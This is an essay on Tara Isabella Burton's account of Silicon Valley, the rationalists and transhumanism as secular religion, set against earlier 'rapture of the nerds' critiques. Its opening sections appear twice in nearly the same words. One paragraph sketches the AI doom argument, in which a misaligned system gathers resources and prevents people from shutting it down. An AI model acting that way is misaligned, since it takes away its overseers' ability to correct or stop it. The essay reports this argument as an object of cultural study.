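# Tara Isabella Burton on AI, apocalypse and the religion of tech culture

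## Who is Tara Isabella Burton, and what does it mean to call a secular belief religious?

Tara Isabella Burton is an American novelist, journalist and theologian who writes about what people believe after they leave organised religion. Burton's subjects in Silicon Valley include technologists who hope to defeat death and the rationalists, a community that grew up around a few blogs and often worries about artificial intelligence. Burton describes this culture as religious. Other critics have called AI prophecy religious too, often as an insult, but Burton mostly does not mean it as one. What Burton means by the word depends on Burton's training and on a particular definition of religion.

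Burton trained in theology and completed a doctorate at Oxford in 2017. In *An Interview with Tara Isabella Burton*, published by the newsletter The Republic of Letters, Burton explained that the thesis dealt with the theology of artistic creation in French "decadent-dandyist" novels, nineteenth-century books about people who turn themselves into works of art. Also in 2017, the news site Vox hired Burton as its first religion reporter. In December 2018, Religion News Service, a non-profit agency, announced Burton as a columnist covering young adults' spirituality and the "Nones", the Americans who claim no religious affiliation.

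Two works of non-fiction followed, alongside three novels. *Strange Rites: New Religions for a Godless World* (2020) is a survey of new American spiritual movements. *Self-Made: Curating Our Image from Da Vinci to the Kardashians* (2023) is a history of the idea that people can create themselves. Its early hero is the painter Albrecht Dürer, who in 1500 painted his own portrait in a pose that artists usually kept for Jesus. Burton told ROL that the thread of the book is "self-divinization", the modern habit of claiming for oneself the creative power once ascribed to God. The same interview has Burton's phrase "magical transhumanism", for the idea that desire is an energy people can harness to become divine. (Transhumanism proper is the project of using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death.)

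Burton is a lecturer and research fellow at the Catholic University of America and, according to Plough's *Tara Isabella Burton*, co-directs "Can Beauty Save the World?", a research project funded by the John Templeton Foundation. Her next book is a history of magic and modernity, and its publication date has slipped. A biographical note in The Creative Process' *Spirituality & Selfhood* listed it for late 2025 from Convergent, while Mere Orthodoxy's *Tara Isabella Burton* lists it for 2027 from Forum. Neither note includes the book's title.

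Burton is open about writing as a practising Christian. On Hope in Source's podcast *Very Online (Strange Rites)* (2020), Burton described a loosely Episcopalian childhood, a period of involvement with witchcraft, and a return to Christianity in an Anglo-Catholic parish, which is Anglican with a very formal liturgy. Burton's politics are on the left. When the host quoted a famous line of 1960s counterculture, "we are as gods", Burton answered that such talk makes "my hackles get up" and mentioned Genesis. In Christian teaching, wanting to be like God is close to the original sin, so a Christian who finds self-divinisation in Silicon Valley already has reason to distrust it. "Self-divinisation" is therefore not a neutral label for Burton, whereas "community" or "ritual" might be. The description may still be accurate, and Burton told ROL that *Self-Made* was "a warning note", not a call to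 return to the pre-modern world.

### Two ways of defining religion

The phrase "secular religion" sounds like a contradiction to many people, especially when the religion concerns machines. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) calls the techno-religion of Silicon Valley "counterintuitive" because sociologists have long assumed that science and technology displace religion. That assumption goes back to Max Weber, who argued that modern people no longer need magic once they can master the world by technical means. Whether Silicon Valley is a counterexample depends on what counts as religion.

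Some definitions of religion, which scholars call substantive, look at what people believe. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor supplied the classic one, which the textbook chapter *Religion* gives as "the belief in supernatural beings". For Tylor, as the scholar of religion McCutcheon puts it, religion is something that individuals do with their minds. By this test, a programmer who believes in no god, spirit or afterlife has no religion, however fervent their views about computers. The test is clear, but according to the textbook it leaves out much of what people around the world believe. The psychologist William James pointed out in 1902 that Buddhism does not need a god.

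Functional definitions are instead based on what religion does for people. In *Religion and Anthropology*, the anthropologist Brian Morris cites J. Milton Yinger's definition of religion as the beliefs and practices a group uses in its struggle with "the ultimate problems of human life", such as death, suffering and injustice. These beliefs need not include a god. The French sociologist Émile Durkheim, the writer Burton relies on most, falls somewhere between the two kinds of definition. He defined religion by sacred things, which a group sets apart and forbids, but thought they mattered because they bound the group together.

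Burton first made sustained use of this tradition when writing about the rationalists in *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice* (2018), a Religion News Service column about a godless winter ceremony in Manhattan. Burton cites Mircea Eliade, a twentieth-century historian of religions, who saw religion as a way of dividing time and space into the sacred and the profane, the extraordinary and the ordinary. On that view, anyone, believer or not, can set hours and places apart. Burton asks readers which ones they set apart, and suggests that book clubs and fitness classes share something with a Catholic liturgy.

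*Strange Rites* defines religion more fully, as a combination of meaning, purpose, community and ritual. Wolfe (2020) explains what Burton means by each in *The Sins and Virtues of New Religions*. Meaning is a sense of what life is about and of what separates good from evil. Purpose is a person's own part in that scheme. Community is the people a person relies on, and ritual is how the group marks time together, in mourning, celebration, penitence or coming of age.

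The book's thesis depends on this definition. According to The Nation's *Among the Nonbelievers*, about a quarter of American adults, and almost 40 percent of those born after 1990, say they have no religious affiliation. Almost three-quarters of the unaffiliated say they believe in some sort of higher power, so Burton does not read these figures as a loss of faith. Burton told Literary Hub's *Tara Isabella Burton* that people are abandoning institutions. They assemble a personal faith from several sources and trust their own feelings over any creed, a style Burton calls "intuitional" rather than "institutional". Burton calls such people the "Remixed", and they include many churchgoers, since 29 percent of self-described Christians believe in reincarnation. Burton finds precedents in nineteenth-century America but argues that the internet and consumer capitalism have made the present wave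 harder to reverse. Late in the book, Burton presents three candidates for a new national creed, which Christianity Today lists as social justice culture, the techno-utopianism of Silicon Valley, and the reactionary alt-right.

SoulCycle, a chain of studios where people pedal stationary bicycles while an instructor exhorts them, shows how Burton's definition applies to something ordinary. A substantive definition would exclude it, since riders don't need to believe in a spirit, but it has all four of Burton's parts. Its meaning comes from the wider wellness movement, which holds that the authentic self is good and the pressures of society corrupt it; sin, if there is any, lies in "insufficient self-attention or self-care". Its purpose is the duty to improve oneself that follows from this creed, and instructors tell riders that they "were created by a purpose, for a purpose". The regulars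 are the community, and the class is the ritual. The class can produce what Durkheim called collective effervescence, which The Gospel Coalition's *Strange Rites* quotes Burton as describing as "a shared intoxication" that people feel when they act together. In an earlier column, quoted by the student magazine Her Campus, Burton called SoulCycle's self-care "an implicitly theological statement".

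But the same exercise works on almost anything. An army regiment gives its members a cause, a role, comrades and ceremony, as does a football club and sometimes a trade union. If all of these are religions, calling techno-utopianism one tells us very little. Morris complains that functional definitions tend to be "quite vague", and reviewers of *Strange Rites* made the same complaint about particular cases. The Nation found some of the parallels forced, among them Burton's claim that techno-utopians treat the body as a source of "moral evil". It also criticized the lack of any account of religious feeling, the "solemn, serious, and tender" mood that James thought essential, and noted how few interviews the book contains. The shortage of interviews seems to me the most damaging point, because a functional definition is a claim about what a practice does for the people in it, which is best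 learned by asking them.

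## Who is Tara Isabella Burton, and what does it mean to call a secular belief religious?

Tara Isabella Burton is an American novelist, journalist and theologian who writes about what people believe after they leave organised religion. Some of that writing is about Silicon Valley, including the rationalists, a community that grew up around a few blogs and often worries about artificial intelligence, and technologists who hope to defeat death. Burton describes this culture as religious. Other critics have said the same of AI prophecy, often as an insult, but Burton mostly does not mean it as one. The word's meaning in Burton's work depends on Burton's training and definition of religion.

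Burton completed a doctorate in theology at Oxford in 2017. In *An Interview with Tara Isabella Burton*, Burton told the newsletter The Republic of Letters that the thesis dealt with the theology of artistic creation in French "decadent-dandyist" novels, nineteenth-century books about people who make themselves into works of art. Also in 2017, the news site Vox hired Burton as its first religion reporter. In December 2018, Religion News Service, a non-profit agency, announced Burton as a columnist covering young adults' spirituality and the "Nones", the Americans who claim no religious affiliation.

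Two works of non-fiction followed, alongside novels. *Strange Rites: New Religions for a Godless World* (2020) surveys new American spiritual movements. *Self-Made: Curating Our Image from Da Vinci to the Kardashians* (2023) is a history of the idea that people can create themselves. Its early hero is the painter Albrecht Dürer, who in 1500 painted his own portrait in a pose that artists usually kept for Jesus. Burton told ROL that a thread running through the book is "self-divinization", the modern habit of claiming for oneself the creative power that people once ascribed to God. The same interview has Burton's phrase "magical transhumanism", for the idea that desire is an energy people can harness to become divine. (Transhumanism proper is the project of using technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death.)

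Burton is a lecturer and research fellow at the Catholic University of America and, according to Plough's *Tara Isabella Burton*, co-directs "Can Beauty Save the World?", a research project funded by the John Templeton Foundation. Her next book is a history of magic and modernity. It was due from Convergent in late 2025, according to a biographical note in The Creative Process' *Spirituality & Selfhood*, but has slipped to 2027 and is now listed with Forum, according to Mere Orthodoxy's *Tara Isabella Burton*. Neither note gives a title.

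Burton writes openly as a practising Christian. On the Hope in Source podcast episode *Very Online (Strange Rites)* (2020), Burton described a loosely Episcopalian childhood, a period of involvement with witchcraft, and a return to Christianity in an Anglo-Catholic parish, which is Anglican with a very formal liturgy. Burton's politics are on the left. When the host quoted a famous line of 1960s counterculture, "we are as gods", Burton answered that such talk makes "my hackles get up" and mentioned Genesis. In Christian teaching, wanting to be like God is close to the original sin, so a Christian who finds self-divinisation in Silicon Valley already has reason to distrust it. For Burton, then, "self-divinisation" is a less neutral label than "community" or "ritual" might be. The description may still be accurate, and Burton told ROL that *Self-Made* was "a warning note" and not a call to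 return to the pre-modern world.

### Two ways of defining religion

The phrase "secular religion" sounds like a contradiction to many people, especially when the religion concerns machines. The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026) calls the techno-religion of Silicon Valley "counterintuitive", because sociologists have long assumed that science and technology drive religion out. That assumption owes much to Max Weber, who held that modern technology replaces magic because it lets people master the world by calculation. Whether Silicon Valley is a counterexample depends on what counts as religion.

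One group of definitions, which scholars call substantive, defines religion by what people believe. The classic example comes from the Victorian anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor, whose definition the textbook chapter *Religion* gives as "the belief in supernatural beings". The religion scholar McCutcheon writes that, for Tylor, religion is something individuals do with their minds. By this test, a programmer who believes in no god or spirit has no religion, however fervent their views about computers. The test is clear, but according to the chapter it leaves out much of what people around the world believe. The psychologist William James had already pointed out in 1902 that Buddhism doesn't need a god.

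Functional definitions are based instead on what religion does for people. The anthropologist Brian Morris, in *Religion and Anthropology*, cites J. Milton Yinger's version, in which a religion is whatever a group believes and practises in its struggle with "the ultimate problems of human life", such as death, suffering and injustice. These beliefs and practices need not involve a god. The definition given by the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, on whom Burton relies heavily, falls somewhere between the two types. Durkheim defined religion by sacred things, meaning things that a group sets apart and forbids, but thought they mattered because they could bind the group together.

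Burton drew on this tradition in *'Hacking the good' from religion at a secular solstice* (2018), a Religion News Service column about a godless winter ceremony in Manhattan. Burton cites Mircea Eliade, a twentieth-century historian of religions who saw religion as a way of dividing time and space into the sacred and the profane, or the extraordinary and the ordinary. Burton asks readers which hours and places they set apart, a question that on this view applies to believers and nonbelievers alike, and suggests that book clubs and fitness classes share something with a Catholic liturgy.

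*Strange Rites* defines religion more fully, as a combination of meaning, purpose, community and ritual. Wolfe (2020), in *The Sins and Virtues of New Religions*, explains what Burton means by each. Meaning is a sense of what life is about and of the difference between good and evil. Purpose is one's part in that scheme. Community is the people one relies on, and ritual is how the group marks the passage of time together, in mourning, celebration, penitence or coming of age.

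The book's thesis rests on this definition. According to The Nation's *Among the Nonbelievers*, about a quarter of American adults, and almost 40 percent of those born after 1990, say they have no religious affiliation. Burton told Literary Hub's *Tara Isabella Burton* that people are abandoning institutions. Burton does not read the figures as a loss of faith, since almost three-quarters of the unaffiliated say they believe in some sort of higher power. Burton uses the name "Remixed" for people who assemble a personal faith from several sources and trust their own feelings over any creed, a style Burton calls "intuitional" rather than "institutional". The habit is common among churchgoers too, and 29 percent of self-described Christians believe in reincarnation. Late in the book, Burton offers three candidates for a new civil religion, which Christianity Today lists as social justice culture,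 the techno-utopianism of Silicon Valley, and the reactionary alt-right.

Burton's definition also covers something as ordinary as SoulCycle, a chain of studios where people pedal stationary bicycles while an instructor exhorts them. A substantive definition would exclude it, since nobody needs to believe in a spirit to ride, but it fits all four parts of Burton's. Its meaning comes from the creed of the wider wellness movement, in which the authentic self is good and society corrupts it; sin, if there is any, lies in "insufficient self-attention or self-care". This creed gives riders a purpose, the duty to improve themselves, and instructors tell them that they "were created by a purpose, for a purpose". The regulars are the community, and the class is the ritual. It can produce what Durkheim called collective effervescence, which Burton describes, in a passage that The Gospel Coalition's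 *Strange Rites* quotes, as "a shared intoxication" among people who act together.

But the same exercise works on almost anything. An army regiment gives its members a cause, a role, comrades and ceremony, and so does a football club or, sometimes, a trade union. If all of these are religions, calling techno-utopianism one tells us little. Morris makes the general complaint that functional definitions tend to be "quite vague". The Nation found some of the parallels in *Strange Rites* forced, and said the book lacked any account of religious feeling, the "solemn, serious, and tender" mood that James thought essential. It also noted how few interviews the book seems to contain. That is probably the most damaging criticism, because a functional definition is a claim about what a practice does for the people in it, which is best checked by asking them.

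*Strange Rites* anticipates part of this. Burton concedes that a given subculture may not meet every criterion, but replies that "they no longer have to" because a person can now get community from a fandom, meaning from activism or techno-utopianism, and ritual from a yoga class. This is a plausible description of how people live, but using it to defend the definition means that the religion belongs to the person who does the mixing and no longer to the group. Techno-utopianism would then be less a religion than a source of one or two ingredients. The sociologist Bradley Campbell (2020), in a review also titled *Strange Rites*, offers a way to accommodate this by asking how far something functions as a religion in someone's life. Campbell proposes treating religion as what Weber called an ideal type, a clear extreme case against which to measure real ones. The regiment is then no longer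 a problem for the definition, because it can score high on some criteria and low on others.

Burton also gives a more practical answer. Some conservatives like to call social justice activists a cult, and Burton told Hope in Source that the book was meant to make such readers stop and ask what a religion is, which needs this one meets and where it locates evil. Stefan Beck objected in the Washington Examiner's *The rite stuff* (2020) that knowing what makes something a religion does not help anyone judge its worth. Burton does not seem to think that a religion's function is all that matters either. The four-part definition leaves out truth, but Burton is a Christian and plainly cares whether a faith is true. Burton told The Creative Process that the "shadow side" of the new spirituality is the attitude that a faith need not be true so long as it "works for you".

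### The shape of an apocalyptic story

People who call a belief about AI religious often mean that it follows a familiar story about the end of the world, rather than that it involves community or ritual. Eschatology is doctrine about how history ends, who is judged and who is saved. Apocalypticism is the narrower belief that the present order will soon end in a sudden, total change. Many nineteenth-century American Protestants, for example, had an eschatology that was hardly apocalyptic, because they expected the world to improve gradually until Christ returned.

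The Book of Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, has all the usual parts. The present is corrupt, ruled by a beast and a great city called Babylon, but a break is coming soon. The city falls, and God judges the dead by what they have done. Those whose names are in the book of life go on to a new heaven and a new earth, where there is no more death or pain. John, the visionary who narrates, can read the signs, and so can any reader who can work out the number of the beast. Understanding the signs gives people a special standing and an urgent job. William Miller, a farmer in New York State, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return around 1843, and tens of thousands of Americans came to believe him.

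A secular eschatology tells a religious story about the end times but replaces God with human or technical causes. Micah Meadowcroft, reviewing Burton in Genealogies of Modernity's *Strange Rites in a Spiritual Wilderness*, sees one in social justice culture and another in Silicon Valley futurism. Both assume that the current order will collapse and promise a perfected society or digital immortality afterwards. The Nation is unenthusiastic about some of Burton's other parallels but grants that the expected Singularity resembles eschatological visions.

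Functioning as a religion is different from telling a story about the end of the world, though, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. SoulCycle has rituals and regular attendees but doesn't predict a doomsday, while a solitary scientist can forecast a catastrophe without having a congregation.

### Rationalists, superintelligence and AI doom

Both questions arise with the rationalists, a community that formed online from the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and Slate Star Codex. Its members try to reason better by learning common errors of human judgement and putting probabilities on their beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made the danger of AI one of the community's main concerns. Some members and sympathisers later turned to ritual, myth and spiritual practice, and are known as postrationalists. Vibecamp, a festival with roots in that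 group, is among the field sites of Burton's current research project, Can Beauty Save the World?

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Those tasks include designing AI, so each advance might speed up the next. The Singularity is the supposed point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. The Nation gives the word a second meaning, describing the Singularity of Burton's *Strange Rites* as the moment when humans and technology fully merge. The difference matters for reading Burton because merging with technology promises people a new kind of life, which merely being surpassed by it does not.

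AI doom is the forecast that superintelligent AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. The usual argument starts from the fact that engineers cannot reliably give an AI system the goals they intend. If a system had other goals, gathering resources and keeping people from switching it off would help it achieve almost any of them, and a system far more capable than people would probably manage to do both. Like Revelation, the forecast has a sudden break and people who say they can read the signs, but it has no judge, and in its starkest version nobody is saved.

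## What has Burton said about rationalists, AI and salvation?

In December 2018, Burton attended the Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony that drew about a hundred people to a theatre in midtown Manhattan. The musician Raymond Arnold led the effort to hold these ceremonies across the United States, and Daniel Speyer, who taught mechanical engineering at Cooper Union, presided over this one. Burton wrote for Religion News Service that participants turned to the four points of the compass to consecrate the room, sang together, and put out LED candles one by one while reflecting on death. A bearded man in a black robe gave speeches. People rose and called out "I am here" as they promised to make a better world for later generations.

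The songs included "Here Comes the Sun" and a Monty Python number, but several were about dying. In one, the singer described how his body would decay after death and finished with a verse about how anti-ageing science or cryogenics might defeat death. Burton noted that the ceremony also included a call for people to commit to scientific research on social problems, including death, if only by giving money.

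Much of the Secular Solstice's resemblance to a church service was deliberate. Participants told Burton that they had come to "hack into the good of religion", meaning to keep the community and shared values but drop God. One said that the previous year's event had turned a group of strangers into a community. The organisers chose to include the hymns and candles, so these aren't signs of a hidden religion. The hope of defeating death is better evidence for Burton's view, because a godless ceremony could do without it and the participants seem to have held it as a belief about the future.

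Burton's second account of the evening, published a little over four years later in *Rational Magic* (The New Atlantis, Spring 2023), is bleaker. The ceremony would have ended in total darkness, but one candle stayed lit. The participants contemplate the finality of death and the non-existence of God, and the "sole avenue for hope" is to support scientific work that might prolong life or abolish death. The candles, which accompanied thoughts about mortality in the 2018 account, now stand for superstitions. The later version sounds more like a doctrine of salvation. Burton doesn't mention AI in either account.

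### Purified minds and an earthly kingdom

A month after her column on the rationalists' solstice ritual, Burton wrote about their ideas in *If God is dead, is it OK if we save ourselves?* (Religion News Service, January 2019). The article is about a text by Eliezer Yudkowsky that she calls the community's "de facto manifesto". The text lists twelve virtues of a rational thinker, beginning with curiosity, "a burning itch to know". Yudkowsky declines to name the most important one, calling it only "the void". He writes that someone who practises the techniques for many years under strict constraints may "glimpse the center" and see that all the techniques are one.

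Burton says this "doesn't sound exactly secular". Burton hears in it the language of religious purification and of gnostic knowledge, the hidden knowledge that some ancient sects believed would save those who had it. In Burton's reading, individuals first purify themselves by removing their biases, which then purifies society and leads to "an earthly kingdom optimized for maximal mental efficiency".

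The lines Burton quotes support the first stage well, but "gnostic" fits loosely, since Yudkowsky published the virtues free online and wanted as many people as possible to practise them. The manifesto also quotes Miyamoto Musashi, a seventeenth-century Japanese swordsman whose treatise ends with a book on the void, so some of its mystical tone probably comes from martial arts. The second stage is mostly Burton's own. None of the quoted lines is about society, and "earthly kingdom" is Burton's phrase for where the project leads.

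Burton also comes closest in this column to using eschatological language about rationalists. Burton writes that secular groups, "like the Marxists of previous centuries", are developing "eschatologies of human self-improvement". These groups include transhumanists who want to reverse ageing and polyamorists who want to redesign relationships. Their stories are of steady improvement without catastrophe.

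Burton stressed this optimism in an argument with the commentator Andrew Sullivan, who had recently called social justice activism a substitute for Christianity and compared its followers to zealots. Burton agreed that it was a kind of religion but thought Sullivan had missed how hopeful such movements were. In Burton's view, the new faith was of a different type, because "salvation has been relocalized" from God to human beings and an old belief in human frailty has collapsed along with the old churches. Burton allowed that the attempt to overcome human nature might be doomed. Burton mentions AI in the column only as Yudkowsky's profession.

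*Strange Rites*, published the next year, grouped the rationalists with transhumanists in "the no-less-utopian culture of Silicon Valley", which the book sets beside social justice activism. Burton also calls the outlook "the Californian ideology", a term from a 1995 essay by Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron. According to *The Old Gods or the New?*, a review of the book on Patheos, the outlook combines personal asceticism with the belief that science can answer the anxieties religion used to address. Wealthy adherents pay for cryopreservation, the freezing of a corpse in the hope of reviving it later, and for research on uploading minds to computers. The reviewer's own term for this is "secular millenarianism", the expectation of a perfect age without God.

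Burton argues in *Strange Rites* that all three rival civic creeds leave judgements of goodness and progress to human beings, not God. The technologists go furthest in applying this to the body. Burton writes of "the seeming tyranny of biology", under which even death looks like an oppressor that people might overthrow.

### From optimism to "techno-apocalypticism"

*Rational Magic* is Burton's longest treatment of the rationalists and has the most about AI, but it focuses on the postrationalists and why they grew dissatisfied. Burton opens with Vogel, a pastor's son who lost his faith, ran a rationalist reading group, and then found something in Nietzsche and occult thought that he had not found in rationalism.

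Burton discusses AI as part of the rationalists' history. Burton writes that Yudkowsky's "chief interest" was saving the world from a hostile artificial intelligence, whose development he saw as "inevitable". He recruited people mainly through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a work of fan fiction nearly 700,000 words long. The Center for Applied Rationality, which members of the community founded in Berkeley in 2012, spread their methods of thinking and adopted the fear of hostile AI. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1 million to Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Burton, a little dismissively, calls the danger Yudkowsky's "pet concern" and does not discuss the reasons for it.

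Burton is mainly interested in what the cause did for the people who joined it. Rationalist culture offered them a "thrilling sense of purpose" and a place among "brilliant, committed young heroes" who would save humanity together. A former senior employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford organisation that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, said his time there was by far the most exciting of his career. He later came to see the movement as a "slightly soulless bureaucracy of good-doing".

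Tyler Alterman, once the centre's director of growth, compared the experience to a vitamin deficiency. He had chosen friends for their usefulness as allies in work on existential risk, and changed his mind only after depression and a stomach illness left him unable to work. Leah Libresco Sargeant, a Catholic writer who had worked at the Center for Applied Rationality, told Burton that rationalists called unexplained cravings of this kind "pica", after the compulsion to eat dirt, which is often a sign that something is missing from a person's diet.

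These interviews provide the kind of evidence that reviewers found scarce in *Strange Rites*, and they complicate the claim that AI risk works as a religion. The cause gave these people plenty of purpose but not enough ritual, beauty or friendship, so they went looking for those elsewhere. Burton reports postrationalists complaining that "unfriendly" AI, like malaria nets, was a technocratic goal that crowded out the rest of life. However, her interviewees are mostly people who left or drifted away, and those who stayed might have described something more like a church.

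Burton's word "techno-apocalypticism" comes from this essay. Burton writes that the "chipper, distinctly liberal optimism" of rationalist culture is giving way to "a kind of techno-apocalypticism", a sense that civilisation has run up against political, cultural and social limits and that "something newer, weirder, maybe even a little more exciting" has to replace it. People in this mood feel that history has stalled, and they want wonder back. Nobody in the passage expects AI to kill everyone. Fear of AI would not fit the chronology either, because on Burton's own account Yudkowsky had that fear from the community's beginnings, in its optimistic phase.

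Near the end of the essay, Burton argues that rationalists and postrationalists are more alike than they look. Rationalists dreamed of "overcoming bias and annihilating death", while postrationalists are more likely to dream of oneness or of integrating their "shadow-selves". Both have faith in what Burton calls "human godliness", the idea that people create the world as well as receive it. Burton's strongest evidence is again the fan fiction, whose hero "wants to discover the laws of magic and become a god". One passage describes a time when humanity's descendants live among the stars and weep to learn that death ever existed. That passage fits what the solstice singers hoped for, though a character's beliefs may not be the author's. Vogel told Burton that an "implicit desire to become a god" ran through Nietzsche, hermetic magic and modern rationality. He declined to say on the record whether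 he had this desire himself.

### Magical transhumanism

Burton has since spent more time on the history of that desire than on the rationalists. In *Of memes and magick*, a 2023 essay for the magazine Aeon, she traced it to the *Corpus Hermeticum*, a collection of writings from the first centuries CE attributed to a legendary sage, Hermes Trismegistus. Its central instruction is that to know God, a person must become like God. Marsilio Ficino translated the collection into Latin in fifteenth-century Florence, and it influenced Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, who rewrote the creation story of Genesis. In Pico's version, God has given every other creature a fixed nature and has none left for Adam, so he tells Adam to choose one.

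The chain continues through Freemasonry and nineteenth-century occultism to the 1960s counterculture, where the futurist Stewart Brand wrote the line about being "as gods", which Burton told ROL had been a rejected title for *Self-Made*. In the 1990s Max More, a leader of the early transhumanist Extropian movement, predicted that technology would turn people into "potentially immortal" posthumans and urged readers to praise Lucifer as a rebel against God. Burton sees a difference of degree between these figures. In Pico, people share in God's work by making themselves, whereas in Brand and More they take God's place.

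In *The Lost Word with Dr. Tara Isabella Burton*, a ten-minute talk at McGill University in November 2024, Burton called the whole tradition "magical transhumanism". Much of the talk is about the magicians' search for the lost language of Eden, which would let a speaker shape reality as well as describe it. John Dee, court astrologer to Elizabeth I, thought he had learned the language of the angels. Burton argued that such magic ends by treating desire as "the engine of reality", and gave as an example the current fashion for "manifesting", or wishing things into existence. Speaking as a Christian and a novelist, Burton preferred a model from the Eastern Orthodox liturgy, in which worshippers welcome angels into the church but do not summon them.

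Rationalists fit this history less well than Burton's single phrase for it suggests. In the Aeon essay, Burton notes that occultists shifted in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries from trying to understand the world to exerting their will. Rationalists belong, if anywhere, with the earlier magicians, who hoped to become godlike by understanding how things work. One longtime member summed up the creed to Burton as "truth for truth's sake". Rationalists try to stop their wishes from influencing their beliefs, which is nearly the opposite of manifesting.

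The evidence of descent is also stronger for some figures than for others. More's praise of Lucifer is explicit, and Nick Land, a philosopher who wanted to speed up capitalism until civilisation collapsed, was a devotee of the occultist Aleister Crowley and moved into his old house. For Yudkowsky, Burton offers only a resemblance and Vogel's remark.

### The argument in steps

Burton has not laid these ideas out as one argument, but together the texts support the following reconstruction:

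1. People who leave organised religion go on needing meaning, purpose, community and ritual, and they find them elsewhere.
2. Rationalist culture offered some of these, including a mission to save humanity and, at the solstice, a ritual that its members designed for the purpose.
3. It also offered a path to salvation, in which people free their minds from bias and use their improved minds to perfect society and defeat death.
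4. Human beings do the saving in this story, so they take over a role that Christians give to God.
5. The ambition to take over that role is much older than Silicon Valley and passed into it from Western magic through the counterculture.
6. The postrationalists gave up the rationalists' methods but kept the ambition, which is why Burton attributes "human godliness" to both.

The third and fourth steps have the strongest support, because Burton can quote rationalists on self-discipline and on ending death. The fifth is the weakest when applied to rationalists. None of the six steps depends on superintelligence, so the argument would be much the same if Yudkowsky had never written about AI.

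Besides salvation, an apocalyptic story needs a perfected world, a sudden break and a last judgement, and Burton's texts supply these unevenly. The perfected world appears in the "earthly kingdom" and in Burton's description of early cyberspace as a "new libertarian Jerusalem", which echoes the holy city in Revelation. A sudden break is harder to find. Land's hoped-for collapse is one, but it comes from outside the rationalist community. The term "techno-apocalypticism" suggests another, but no event or date is attached to it. There is no last judgement. Bias is something like sin in the 2019 column, but nobody condemns those who fail to get rid of it.

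Critics of the AI world often say that it has a priesthood. In *Rational Magic*, the closest Burton comes is to describe Silicon Valley's "faith in intelligent creators" who could get humanity "out of the mess of being human", and the young heroes who wanted to save it. These passages describe admiration for founders and a sense of heroism, which fall short of a priesthood. The Aeon essay uses stronger language, describing the adepts of early modern magic as "the elect", with a "priestcraft" of their own, and calling those who profit from online attention "digital magi". Burton applies that last term to platform owners and meme makers, but not to AI researchers.

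Burton does not seem to have published an essay, talk or interview that presents AI doom as an eschatology. Burton's husband, the philosopher Dhananjay Jagannathan, took up the subject in *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence* (2024). Readers could easily mistake that essay for Burton's because it appeared in The Line of Beauty, a newsletter the two write together. Burton's own newsletter is about language, magic, art and God. The latest posts listed in *The Lost Word*, Reletter's mid-2026 directory entry for it, deal with words, carnival, falling in love and solitude. The entry also gives the title of Burton's next book, *The Great Work*, the alchemists' name for making the philosopher's stone.

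Anyone who cites Burton for the view that AI doom is a secular apocalypse is therefore drawing an inference. It is an easy inference, because the rationalists Burton describes have a mission to save the world and an enemy that could end it. But Burton writes about people who claim divine power for themselves, while the doom forecast is about people losing control to something they have made. That is closer to the stories of Babel and Prometheus, which Burton mentions in the Aeon essay as old warnings against grasping at such power. On this reading, Yudkowsky shares the ambition Burton distrusts when he writes about the end of death, but his warnings about AI resemble Burton's own.

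## How does Burton's argument differ from earlier "rapture of the nerds" critiques?

Burton writes mainly about people who want to become gods. Most other writers who call Silicon Valley's hopes religious start instead with the end of the world, and their stock joke is that the Singularity is "the rapture of the nerds".

### Where the joke comes from

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod used the joke in *The Cassini Division* (1998), a space opera whose heroine mocks a faction that has given up human bodies to live as machines. *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds* (Shalizi, 1999), a review of the novel, quotes it as "the Rapture for nerds". MacLeod probably did not invent it. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), an online discussion among Doctorow, Lebkowsky, Newcomb and others, the novelist Charles Stross recalled MacLeod saying he had picked it up elsewhere.

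The Rapture is the belief, common among American evangelicals, that Christ will suddenly take believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. In The Nation's *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (2024), the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn explained the version she learned while studying theology at the Moody Bible Institute in Chicago. It divides history into "dispensations", stages in which God reveals himself in different ways. The world inevitably gets worse until God destroys it, but the chosen escape in time and receive glorious new bodies.

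Like the Rapture, the Singularity that the inventor Ray Kurzweil and others imagine arrives at a particular moment and gives people new bodies or frees them from bodies altogether. Its believers always expect it soon. *The singularity and the rapture* (2012) compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an evangelical author who claimed that the events he forecast would happen within a generation. Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, remarked that people who predict a utopia always expect it before they die.

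Stross and Cory Doctorow used the joke as the title of their 2012 comic novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds*. Its hero, according to Publishers Weekly, is a Welsh potter whose parents have left him to join an interplanetary "smartcloud". He is called for jury service to decide which of the posthumans' gifts are too dangerous to accept. Neither writer was especially hostile to the idea. Doctorow described the book's attitude as "measured ambivalence", and Stross said that uploading to "AI heaven" would be "kind of cool".

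The "rapture of the nerds" joke is about hope, and it fits AI doom badly because the Rapture rescues the chosen before the disaster, whereas nobody escapes in the starkest doom forecast.

### The same story in popular science

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so they can live there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In those books, the ageing body causes the alienation, and people escape the body by uploading their minds into machines.

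Geraci compared the books with ancient texts that, according to Geraci and Robinson, included 2 Baruch, 4 Ezra, 1 Corinthians and Revelation. The Jewish works 2 Baruch and 4 Ezra date from the decades after Rome destroyed the Temple in 70 CE. In 1 Corinthians, Paul promises that the dead will rise with bodies that do not decay. For a later book, *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci also interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the online world Second Life.

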